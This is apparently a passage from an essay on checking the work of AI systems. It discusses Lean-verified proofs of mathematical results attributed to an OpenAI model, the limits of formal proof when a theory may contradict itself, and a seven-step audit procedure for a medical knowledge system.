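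Formal proofs can greatly reduce how much a person has to read. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten earlier results with a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs. The files contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, according to Quartz (2026). A mathematician who trusts Lean can skip the arguments and check only the ten formal statements, the definitions they use and any extra assumptions. That check matters because the same model found and formalised the arguments, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. An error in interpreting a problem could therefore also appear in its formal statement.

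Checking proofs by computer helps science less than it helps mathematics, because a proof shows only what follows from a theory's statements, which may be false. A proof shows nothing if the theory contradicts itself, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement. Lean would then accept both a proof that all plans are safe and a proof that none are.

### An audit that somebody could carry out now

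An auditor of the theory of medicines could combine these methods in the following order.

1. **Write down the expected answers.** Before she sees the system's answers, she chooses some patients, including unusual ones, and notes what the system should recommend. This makes it harder for a plausible answer to talk her out of a correct one. It can't help with patients she didn't think of, or where her own knowledge is wrong.

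2. **Search the formal part for contradictions and broken limits.** A program looks for statements that conflict and for patients who would receive a dangerous plan, such as 8 grams of paracetamol. This can find faulty combinations anywhere in the formal part. It misses dangers for which nobody has written a limit, and statements that exist only in ordinary language. On a large theory it may also run out of time, which doesn't prove that no fault exists.

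3. **Test the formal limits against their meaning.** Somebody who didn't write the limits reads each one and tries it on cases that should break it. A patient who takes both products would expose the first translation of the 4-gram rule, and a child with a recorded weight of 0 would expose the rule about body weight. Mistranslations survive if none of the test cases triggers them.

4. **Read a random sample with planted faults.** The auditor checks each statement against sources outside the system and records how many planted faults she finds. This reveals common errors and gives an upper limit on the rest. It will usually miss rare faults, and it can't show that a needed statement is absent. As Clancey found with MYCIN, a correct rule can also leave out the reason that would tell a reader when to break it.

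5. **Find the statements that matter to high-stakes answers.** She sets each stated reason to true and then to false, as the village council could do with the slurry. This identifies the reasons that most need checking, but it can't show whether they are true.

6. **Check the influential statements in the world.** A laboratory can measure the paracetamol in a sachet, and a hospital can look at what happened to patients who took both products. This is the only step that can refute a false statement that fits everything else the system and its sources contain. It is slow, and for some statements, such as those about a manufacturer's intentions, there is no decisive test.

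7. **Compare answers with outcomes, and repeat the audit after updates.** The auditor keeps a random sample of the system's predictions and checks them once the results are known. This can expose errors from any part of the system, including a network that scores hypotheses badly. For harms that are rare or haven't happened yet, there will be too few outcomes to compare, and an update can introduce faults that the last audit had no chance to find.
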